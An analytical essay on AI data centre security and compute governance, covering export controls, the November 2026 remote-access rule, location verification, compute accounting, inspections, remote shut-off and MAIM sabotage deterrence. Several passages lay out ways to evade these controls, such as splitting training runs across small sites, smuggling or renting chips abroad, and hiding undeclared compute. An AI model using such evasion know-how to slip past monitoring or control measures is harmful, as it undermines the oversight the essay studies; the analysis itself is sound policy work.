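Companies can safely publish the grade of attacker they aim to stop, which sites and models the claim covers, who checked it and when, and whether serious problems remain unfixed. They have good reason to withhold alarm settings, staff rotas and details of unfixed flaws. Cryptographers have long designed systems to remain secure even when an attacker knows everything except the key, and some data centre protections also work when attackers know about them. If hardware limits a connection to one megabit a second, a thief gains little from knowing the limit. But a thief who knows that an alarm sounds after 100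 gigabytes could take 99 and wait.

Even by disclosing only what type of attacker it can stop, a company may reveal a weakness. If it claims protection only from criminals, foreign states learn that they might be able to steal its model weights. A state capable of the theft could probably learn this without the disclosure, but customers and legislators could not.

SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction, justify it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some redactions and aims to have credible outside experts review them. Outside review is an effective check on redactions only if the reviewers can read the redacted passages and publicly object when a redaction is unjustified.

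Inspectors could read the most sensitive details of a developer's security on its premises and take away only their conclusions. This would make it harder to compare companies or re-examine old evidence, but that is a reasonable trade-off, because if a regulator held full reports on every developer, a spy who obtained them would learn how to steal from all of them.

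## Compute governance: proposals and rules in force

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both use the number of operations used to train a model to decide which developers have security duties. This is a simple form of compute governance, which means governing AI through control over computing power or information about it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for it. An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and chips. Anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost, and a government cannot measure or ration talent without intruding on people's freedom. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and nobody else can use a chip while one customer is using its full capacity.

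Sastry and colleagues credit computing power with four useful properties:

- *Detectable.* Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large building with heavy power and cooling.
- *Excludable.* Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it.
- *Quantifiable.* Officials can count chips and measure their speed.
- *Made by a concentrated supply chain.* One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML builds. In 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data centre AI processors.

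These properties could help governments with visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is building advanced AI. Allocation means influencing who gets computing power, for instance by subsidising university researchers or refusing exports to a rival state. Enforcement means using chips to make people obey rules, most simply by withholding chips from anyone who doesn't.

A government could instead regulate only how people use finished models. Sastry and colleagues think this would miss the worst risks, because a single copy of a model needs few machines and is hard to find, especially if a thief is running it. Developers need the most hardware in one place during training.

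### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 100,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. The chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so they achieve 40% of that speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

The run passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations on its third day and California's 10²⁶ on its 29th.

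An H100 draws about 700 watts, and its share of the server, network and cooling roughly doubles that. The cluster therefore draws about 140 MW, as much as 112,000 American households by the conversion in the South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). One of the eight buildings at Stargate Abilene draws close to the same amount. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 MW existed in 2023, so an investigator would have had a short list to check.

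How much the investigator could learn depends on where the information comes from:

| Source of information | What it reveals | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | The building, its cooling, substation and generators, and so its likely maximum power | Which chips are inside and what they are doing |
| The grid company's meters | Actual demand, including the swings typical of training | Whose model it is and how many operations the run has used |
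| The cloud provider's records | The customer, the number of chips, the hours and the pattern of traffic | The training data and what the model can do |
| The developer's records | The model, the data and the test results | Possibly nothing, if the developer is honest and keeps good records |

Power figures can show that a site is too small for a given training run, but not that the run took place. The site's 140 MW over 100 days could have supported a run of anywhere from 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, if the chips achieved 20% of their top speed, to 4.3 × 10²⁶, if they achieved 50%. Chips that did twice as much work per watt would double both figures. The site could also have spent the 100 days answering customers' questions, with no training run at all.

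### How well the four properties hold up

A developer who wanted to avoid attention could split the example run across 20 sites of 5,000 chips. Each site would draw about 7 MW, below the 10 MW threshold for in-house data centres in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the 50 MW threshold in NERC's draft grid standards. Training normally needs very fast links between chips, but newer methods let each site work alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results, so ordinary long-distance lines may be enough. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters this way across three continents. The example run would need almost 6,000 times as many operations, so this is weak evidence that a secret run of that size would work. Splitting the run would also not hide the purchase of 100,000 chips.

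Smuggling is a bigger problem for excludability. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of which workers had relabelled with a fake brand name. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told senators that some of the company's chips reached China despite the restrictions, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

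Chinese companies can get around an export ban without smuggling by renting chips located in other countries. The owner of a chip in Malaysia can refuse a Chinese customer but may want the revenue. The ban therefore keeps Chinese customers from using these chips only if the owners have a reason to refuse them, which is why recent American rules have shifted from the companies that buy chips to those that rent them out.

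As algorithms become more efficient, the same number of operations produces a more capable model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. If that continues, a developer could match the example's model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations after 14 months, and with fewer than 10²⁵ after about three and a half years. Some specialised models, such as those for biology, may be dangerous at far smaller sizes. The leading developers also benefit from better algorithms, and they usually use the savings to train more capable models. A threshold in operations is therefore a reasonable way to identify the leading developers, but it is likely to miss some dangerous models, and legislators need to review it regularly.

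The concentrated supply chain gives governments the most control over chips before they are first sold. After that, chips pass through server makers, distributors and resellers, most of them much smaller and harder to monitor than TSMC or Nvidia. Restricting sales may also weaken this control, because a country that cannot buy foreign chips has a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues list this "decoupling" among the risks.

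### Which instruments exist

| Instrument | In force | Proposed, withdrawn or still in research |
|---|---|---|
| Register of large clusters | An EU database of data centres' energy use, without a count of AI chips | An international chip registry; an American reporting duty, withdrawn in 2025 |
| Reports of large training runs | A duty to notify the European Commission of models above 10²⁵ operations | An American duty from 10²⁶ operations, withdrawn in 2025 |
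| Know-your-customer checks by cloud providers | Conditions on some American chip licences | A general American duty to identify foreign customers |
| Chip export licences | American licences, widened in November 2026 | A ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China |
| Limits on remote use | The American rule of 19 November 2026 | The Remote Access Security Act |
| Location verification | No general legal duty | The Chip Security Act |
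| Limits built into chips | None | Caps on how many chips can work together; training runs that need several parties' approval |

The United States briefly had both a register and a reporting duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. The example's cluster exactly meets the second threshold (100,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁰). The order counted only machines in a single data centre, so a company could have avoided reporting the cluster by splitting it between two sites of 50,000 chips, but it would still have had to report the training run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

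The main duty is now the European one. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission therefore learns about the model but not about other uses of the cluster. The EU's energy database covers sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, which includes nearly every AI data centre, but it does not distinguish a training cluster from a bank's servers. The British Bill would not at first require a count of AI chips either.

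A useful register would need only a few more facts, such as the number and type of AI chips, who owns them and who uses most of them. Operators already know most of this from purchasing and billing records. The register would also be a list of targets for thieves and foreign armed forces, so the government would have to protect it.

### What cloud providers can check

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes using cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. A provider would secure its machines, keep records, check what its largest customers are doing and, if necessary, cut them off.

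Identity verification establishes who the customer is and, if the customer is a company, who ultimately owns it. Providers have to check ownership because a newly registered company in Singapore, for example, may be a front for another business.

Compute accounting estimates how many operations the customer has used by multiplying the number of chips by the hours used and the chips' speed. The example comes to 240 million chip-hours, which would be easy to notice on a bill.

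Workload classification distinguishes training from serving by the pattern of traffic between chips, without reading the customer's data. A customer could disguise the pattern at some cost. Reinforcement learning also makes the patterns harder to tell apart, because the model generates many answers during training, as it does when serving users.

Heim and colleagues argue that providers already have most of the information they need for know-your-customer checks. That is probably right for customers who use one provider. If a customer splits the work evenly among five providers, each sees only a fifth of the total, so somebody would have to combine their figures. The checks also miss developers that own their chips, such as Google and Meta, so a government would have to ask those companies directly.

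In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those training large models with dangerous cyber capabilities. It does not appear to have finalised the rule. Much of the pressure to check customers now comes from export law, and the law firm WilmerHale advises data centre developers to check who their tenants and cloud customers are and what they will use the chips for.

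### Export licences and the remote-access rule

The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Until January 2026, its default was to refuse them. It now considers applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the conditions include testing in the United States and proof that American customers have enough supply. The text in the Federal Register says that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. The buyer must also run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

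American export controls largely did not cover the remote use of chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in another country.

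Quartz (2026) reported in May that some Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia might also have obtained Blackwell chips through subsidiaries without the necessary licences. BIS (2026) stated in guidance dated 31 May that companies with a parent in China need a licence wherever they receive the chips. A spokesperson said this had been the rule since 2023.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the aim as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

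1. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, must consider how the data centre that receives them will use them.
2. They need a licence if they know that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China.
3. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit.
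4. The rule also applies if the use changes later. An operator that bought chips to serve local banks cannot simply rent them to a Chinese AI developer.
5. Sites that already provided this much computing power to such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip like those in the example scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to 750 such chips, which draw about 1 MW. At 40% utilisation, they would take 386 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. The threshold therefore allows modest commercial use but makes it hard to train a leading model at one site.

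A Chinese developer could evade the rule by renting 700 chips from each of many unconnected operators, although it would have to train across all of them. A founder could also move a company's headquarters and parent company out of China, or use a reseller to hide the company's identity. American export law partly addresses the use of resellers because it treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so an operator cannot avoid liability by choosing not to ask.

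The rule appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, because delivering a chip to one is not an export. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The bill would give BIS explicit power over remote use, which it now has to regulate through shipments of hardware. That would be a firmer basis than the present one, since Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable".

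The November rule also extended the ordinary licence requirement to exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of smuggling. The requirement does not apply if the recipient is a qualifying company with its headquarters or parent in the United States.

### Finding a chip after it has been sold

A licence depends on the buyer's word about where the chips will go. Location verification would test it. In the "ping" method, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number to sign with its secret key, as in attestation, and measures the delay before the reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres a millisecond, so:

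greatest possible distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is no more than 600 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply, however good its connection. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer.

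The method fails if a smuggler extracts the chip's key and installs it on a machine in Singapore, so the key needs the same protection as in attestation. A chip that stops responding may be in China, in a warehouse or broken, and an inspector would have to find out which. Most importantly, the method locates the chip and not its user, so a company in Beijing could train a model on a rented chip in Malaysia that would pass every test.

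CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for dealing with large-scale chip smuggling. The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether it would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

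The Act may not lead to pings. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department can choose the mechanism, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would be enough. Rehman objects that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The objection is sound, but the department could address it with unannounced audits.

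The Chip Security Act is part of the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass, according to Techkoll. The same bill contains the Match Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. The ban would last at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

### Security conditions on foreign data centres

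An export licence can also require the buyer to protect the chips and whatever runs on them. BIS's October 2024 rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, let trusted foreign data centres obtain approval in advance, so their suppliers would not need a licence for each shipment. In return, the operators had to accept checks on their security and their customers.

The diffusion rule of January 2025 extended the same bargain worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easy terms for close allies. Most other countries would have received a default allowance of 790 million units of processing performance up to 2027, about half of the example's cluster. Companies could exceed this allowance by becoming approved operators, which required them to meet baseline security obligations from 15 January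 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, so a developer could not store them at a poorly protected foreign site without permission.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it. The control on model weights is also gone. Other export restrictions still apply, such as those on dealings with sanctioned companies, but no specific licence now requires a developer to show that a foreign data centre can protect its weights.

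The administration has negotiated conditions project by project instead. In November 2025 it approved exports to G42, which leads the planned campus in Abu Dhabi, and to the Saudi company Humain, of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The government did not publish these in detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether they cover the theft of model weights or mainly the diversion of chips to China.

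Individual deals can be stricter than a general rule, because officials can adapt them to the site and the buyer wants the next shipment. The government keeps that leverage for as long as the operator keeps expanding. But if the conditions are secret, no one else can use them as a standard. A company planning a data centre in Brazil, for example, cannot know what level of security would win approval. Under the diffusion rule, which was slow and unpopular with allies, operators knew what to build.

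### Objections and replies

One concern is civil liberties, because cloud providers would have to monitor their customers for the state, and the records could expose private information and business secrets. Sastry and colleagues take this seriously and recommend exempting small-scale and non-AI computing. That answer is convincing at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, since no private individual rents 240 million chip-hours, but less convincing at 750 chips, where an operator has to investigate the ownership of fairly ordinary businesses. Tracking chips also arouses suspicion abroad. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any, but a legal duty to report their location would make such denials harder to believe.

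Compute rules differ greatly in what they cost operators. Reporting a total from existing bills is cheap. A licence requirement can be expensive, because a late decision may leave a finished building empty, and an operator may turn away lawful customers for fear of making a mistake. Officials could reduce this cost by setting firm deadlines and providing a clear list of documents to collect.

Evasion is a stronger objection. Supporters rightly reply that controls can be useful without stopping every chip, since smuggled chips cost more, come without normal support and are hard to assemble into a large cluster. But if CNAS's median estimate is right, more chips were smuggled in a single year than there are in the example, though they probably went to many different buyers. With that much smuggling, controls can delay a well-funded state and raise its costs, but they give no assurance that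 it is not training a leading model.

The last objection is that the rules protect large companies, which can afford compliance more easily than new cloud providers. The November rule also exempts qualifying American companies from the new licence requirement in five countries, giving them an advantage over local competitors. Supporters can answer that reporting duties for the largest training runs don't affect small developers, because 100,000 chips at $30,000 each cost $3 billion. That answer doesn't apply to licences, which smaller operators need too. Sastry and colleagues recommend procedural safeguards and regular reviews of which technology is under control. Published criteria would probably help newcomers most, because companies with good access to officials have an advantage when the terms are secret.

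## Where security and compute governance support and obstruct each other

Most rules on computing power assume that a government can find the hardware an advanced model runs on. A thief who copies the weights to other hardware escapes those rules, which is the basis of a common argument for securing data centres first:

1. A rule on who may run a model works only if nobody can copy the model to hardware outside the rule's reach.
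2. Only strong security prevents such copying.
3. Strong security therefore has to come before rules on use.

The claim about copying is too strong, because a stolen model still needs chips to run, and controls on chips can limit what a thief does with it. Suppose one copy needs 16 chips. With 750 chips, the threshold in the American remote-access rule, a thief could run 46 copies at once, far too few to replace a large workforce or serve a country. But one copy may be enough to help somebody design a pathogen, and chip controls do little to prevent that.

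The claim about security holds only if "security" means more than a well-guarded building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes three other ways to control copies of a model. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. It could also keep part of the calculation, such as one layer of the model, in a monitored data centre, so that the rest is useless without it. Governments could put nearly all AI chips under controls that stop them from running the model. These methods still depend, respectively, on preventing a capable attacker from extracting a key, rebuilding the missing layer or finding an uncontrolled chip.

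Some compute rules can work before security is strong. A government can count chips and require reports of large training runs while model weights are still poorly protected. Theft makes those rules less useful, because a thief gets a model without training it, but the government can still see who is building new models.

Security might replace some agreements between countries. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the United States could govern the most advanced AI through its own laws, at least for a while, if strong export controls and very strong protection of model weights preserved its lead.

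### Models that anyone can download

The argument fails for open-weight models, because no security measure can confine a file that the developer has published. A government would have to control the hardware instead. Scher and Thiergart think this would be very difficult but perhaps feasible if the model needs more than 64 leading chips, and probably infeasible if it runs on consumer hardware. Controls on data centre chips could still have some effect if home computers ran the model much more slowly.

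The last good opportunity to control an open-weight model is therefore before its release. A government could require tests first and refuse permission to publish if the results were bad enough. This would give officials considerable power over publication, so it is easier to justify for a few very capable models than for open models in general. It also would not cover models that developers publish in countries without such a rule.

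### Proving to another country that the weights have not moved

An agreement between countries might require developers to monitor a model for attempts to make weapons. Scher and Thiergart write that, for this to work, inspectors must know about every running copy of the model, and each copy must have the agreed monitoring. They think the most promising approach is to keep the model's weights at a small number of monitored sites.

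Developers may do this anyway to prevent theft, and RAND's security levels assume that the company wants to protect its model. Under the agreement, however, the company and the government of the country where it operates are also suspects. A rival country could not accept the self-certification that the draft SL5 standard allows, because the company's security chief might be helping to move the weights.

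Scher and Thiergart suggested international collaboration on security as one solution. They roughly estimated that the whole approach, which nobody had tried, had a medium chance of being feasible with one to five years of work.

A domestic regulator can accept weaker technical evidence than a rival state would need, because it can demand records, question employees and fine a company that lies.

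### Equipment that serves both owners and inspectors

Much of the equipment that protects a model could also help an inspector:

| Equipment | Use to the owner | Use to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Releases the weights only to machines with approved software | Shows whether a site is running the model that passed the required tests |
| Activity logs | Help to detect and investigate break-ins | Show how many chip-hours each job used |
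| Tamper-evident cases | Reveal that a technician has opened a server | Reveal that the operator has altered a chip or monitoring device |
| Hardware limits on data speed | Slow the theft of weights | Keep a group of chips from joining a larger training run |

The speed limit is the best example of this overlap. Scher and Thiergart propose groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry text answers, but not the large updates that chips exchange during training. At one megabit a second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take 93 days, and so would sending a single training update of that size. A large training run needs many such exchanges, even with methods that make them less frequent.

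Logs could support what researchers call compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips did, inspectors check the declaration, and both sides work out whether the unexplained time is enough for a forbidden training run. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If the operator accounted for 98% of the chips' time, the other 2% could hide 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the EU's threshold. To rule out a secret run of 10²⁵ operations, the operator would have to account for at least 99.2%. Large clusters probably lose more than 0.8% of their time to faults, so inspectors would need a way to distinguish broken chips from chips doing undeclared work.

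*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check such declarations. It draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months.

- Security features inside the chips could record traces of their work.
- Taps on the network could intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work.
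- Sensors could measure physical signs such as power use, while a separate trusted cluster repeats samples of the declared calculations.
- Whistleblower programmes could protect and reward staff who report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies could gather their own evidence, including evidence of hidden data centres.

Inspectors can see most by using features built into the chips, but they then have to trust the chip maker. An AI developer may reasonably trust Nvidia, but China has already questioned the company about alleged back doors. Baker and colleagues list an open research problem: how to scan a chip's physical layout and check that it matches the design. Taps and sensors avoid some of this difficulty because two countries could build and examine them together. They could also fit some versions to existing chips.

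Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around any of the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblowing, interviews and spying are available now, but they work less well when only a few loyal people know about the violation.

### Inspectors and secrets

An SL5 site is supposed to admit as few people as possible, and a foreign inspector might be a spy. Even an honest inspector could reveal the site's layout or its researchers' methods.

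Inspections have met resistance before. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control during the Cold War. The agreements reached in the early 1970s relied on satellites, aerial photography and other means that each side could use alone. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets.

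Satellites are less useful for AI because they cannot show what chips are calculating. Belfield suggests that inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest clusters, and only for tampering with the monitoring equipment. This could work well against large violations, which need many machines. If an operator had altered a tenth of its racks, an inspector who checked 29 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered rack. Random checks would be poor at detecting the theft of a model, which may involve only one machine.

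A site's location also affects what an inspector might see. Scher and Thiergart advise countries to build AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities and other computing, so that close monitoring exposes fewer unrelated secrets. The American policy of leasing land on Army bases for data centres conflicts with this advice. The United States would be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors to a base, so these sites could be hard to include in a future agreement.

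### Monitoring devices and remote shut-off

Network taps and other devices that read traffic between chips would be targets for intruders. So would the trusted cluster that repeats calculations, because it may need its own copy of the model. Inspectors could reduce the risk by placing the cluster inside the protected site and letting it send out only a short result, such as whether a declaration matched the calculation. The developer would still have to trust the cluster's hardware and software.

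Remote shut-off is riskier because it lets someone stop the chips rather than just observe them. Belfield lists remote enforcement and multiparty control among the features governments might require in advanced chips. A regulator could use remote enforcement to stop an illegal training run. But a foreign army that stole the controls could disable thousands of data centres remotely, and a government could use the controls against a company it disliked.

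Baker and colleagues recommend caution about monitoring tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Suppose five institutions each hold a key and any three can stop the chips. If an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing each key and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least three is about 0.1%, compared with 5% if there were only one key. But any three holders could block a justified shutdown by refusing, and a flaw in the shut-off software might let an attacker bypass the keys.

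A legal order to a data centre's staff is slower than an off switch in every chip, but harder to hijack. Staff can confirm who sent the order and stop only the machines concerned. Governments should therefore try orders and regular drills before requiring the switches. A switch would make more sense for exported chips or hostile operators, where staff might ignore an order.

An automatic shut-off might avoid the need to trust whoever holds the keys. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a speculative version in which a country arranges for its own AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure to degrade if credible evidence shows that it has broken its word. However, the country could train new AI systems without the mechanism. The proposed answer is to make their discovery another trigger, which works only if somebody finds them. An enemy would also have a strong reason to fake the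 evidence.

### A few sites or many

Concentrating model weights and chips in a few sites makes them easier to guard and inspect, but an enemy then knows where to strike. In *Clouds of war* (2026), UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes the March 2026 strikes in the Gulf as the first documented case of armed forces deliberately targeting commercial data centres. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects the largest AI campuses to become high-value strategic targets.

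Dispersing the work reduces this danger but gives inspectors more sites to watch. Encrypted backups add little to the inspectors' workload, because nobody can run a backup without its key. Inspectors could concentrate on the few places that hold keys, but they would also need to fully monitor every site that runs a copy of the model.

### Reporting on security before audits

Belfield proposes adding duties for developers in four stages as models become more capable and risky:

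1. Developers notify the government of their largest training runs beforehand, and later have to assess the risks or get approval.
2. They report how they protect the training process and the weights. These protections gradually become stricter and more formal, perhaps using RAND's levels.
3. Auditors receive anonymised reports of how the largest data centres use their chips, and regulators may eventually inspect the sites.
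4. Regulators decide whether a developer may release a high-risk model, based on independent tests.

The usage reports don't have to reveal what the chips are calculating. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips and learns only whether each chip is in use. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared job.

Putting security before audits is sensible, because audits create new records and give more people access, and reporting weak security does not fix it. Regulators should require developers to meet a minimum level of protection before detailed audits begin, and should meet it themselves if they will store the results.

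Companies would have a strong reason to cooperate, because governments could limit large purchases of advanced chips to those that complied. Belfield proposes extending this arrangement to countries. An international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set standards and check compliance, and members would withhold advanced chips from countries that did not meet the standards. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. It might then harmonise rules among those allies, but it could not reassure the United States and China about each other.

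Belfield acknowledges that the plan also depends on leading models continuing to need huge concentrations of chips. The security duties in the EU and California partly match the second stage, but neither jurisdiction requires regular reports on how data centres use their chips.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

So far, stronger security has supported compute governance except where it keeps inspectors out. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, raises a different problem. It argues that powerful states will threaten to sabotage any rival that seems close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work, because a state that built it alone might dominate the others or lose control of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

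The sabotage could start with cyber-attacks on a training run and end with attacks on data centres and power supplies. According to the theory, no country will risk a sudden attempt at dominance if every country's projects are vulnerable. Each country therefore has reason to worry if a rival puts its chips underground or makes its networks impossible to enter. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) draws a parallel with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences because they could undermine nuclear deterrence.

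Delaney concludes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that people who prefer this kind of deterrence to an American race for superintelligence should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want SL5. Weaker security would let rivals see more and use cyber-attacks instead of missiles. People who prefer the race, Delaney adds, should want hardened sites and training spread over many locations.

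Delaney also estimates how likely sabotage is to slow AI. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show that someone can find each step plausible and still doubt that all three would happen.

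### The critics and the replies

Much of the criticism concerns when a country should attack. In nuclear deterrence, the launch of a weapon is a clear event, but Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, finds no equally clear red line for AI. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the red line. MIRI objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this line is very late, and that developers could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack.

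Rivals may also misread what they see. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of China buying chips for an ordinary national cloud service and the United States mistaking this for a race to superintelligence. Spying could reduce such mistakes, but a country that discovers a spy cannot easily tell whether the spy came to watch its progress or to steal its model.

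Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyber-attack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive. Small acts of sabotage could also warn a rival before larger ones. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. This is a reasonable defence of some ambiguity, but a state could still attack a harmless project by mistake.

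Another objection is that sabotage would only delay a project. Developers can return to an earlier checkpoint. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the two war games that MIRI describes, sabotage slowed AI development without stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can still be useful, because a rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. They also argue that hardening its sites and refusing to negotiate would reveal a rival's hostile intentions.

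That last argument is weak after the Gulf strikes. A government may put a data centre underground because drones have already hit others nearby. The UAE, for example, reportedly plans to put sensitive data inside mountains, which does not look like an attempt to dominate the world.

RAND researchers have argued for nearly the opposite policy. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that MAIM could create a "hair-trigger balance", with each side ready to attack on doubtful evidence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure so that nobody expects a first strike to succeed. He would combine this with promises not to attack and better intelligence about rivals. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger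 and Mueller (2026) also call for a more resilient AI industry to help deter conflict.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would give one country complete control. If so, hardening should calm both sides, but if a small lead could quickly become permanent, building a hardened training site might provoke an attack before the site is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja say the danger of conflict comes from the race itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that a race raises the risk of escalation, but predicts that deterrence will be temporary because better chips and algorithms will keep making advanced AI easier to build.

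MIRI would set the red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors could monitor these more easily than the abilities of a secret model, but earlier red lines would delay some of AI's benefits. They would also make deterrence depend on compute governance. MIRI points out that the original proposal is partly circular, because countries would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections but would need inspections to know when the threat applies.

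The safer way to show outsiders what an AI data centre is doing would be to protect the model weights and let inspectors check how many chips the site has and how it uses them. Deliberately leaving the weights exposed would be riskier, because spies who got in to observe a model could also copy it.

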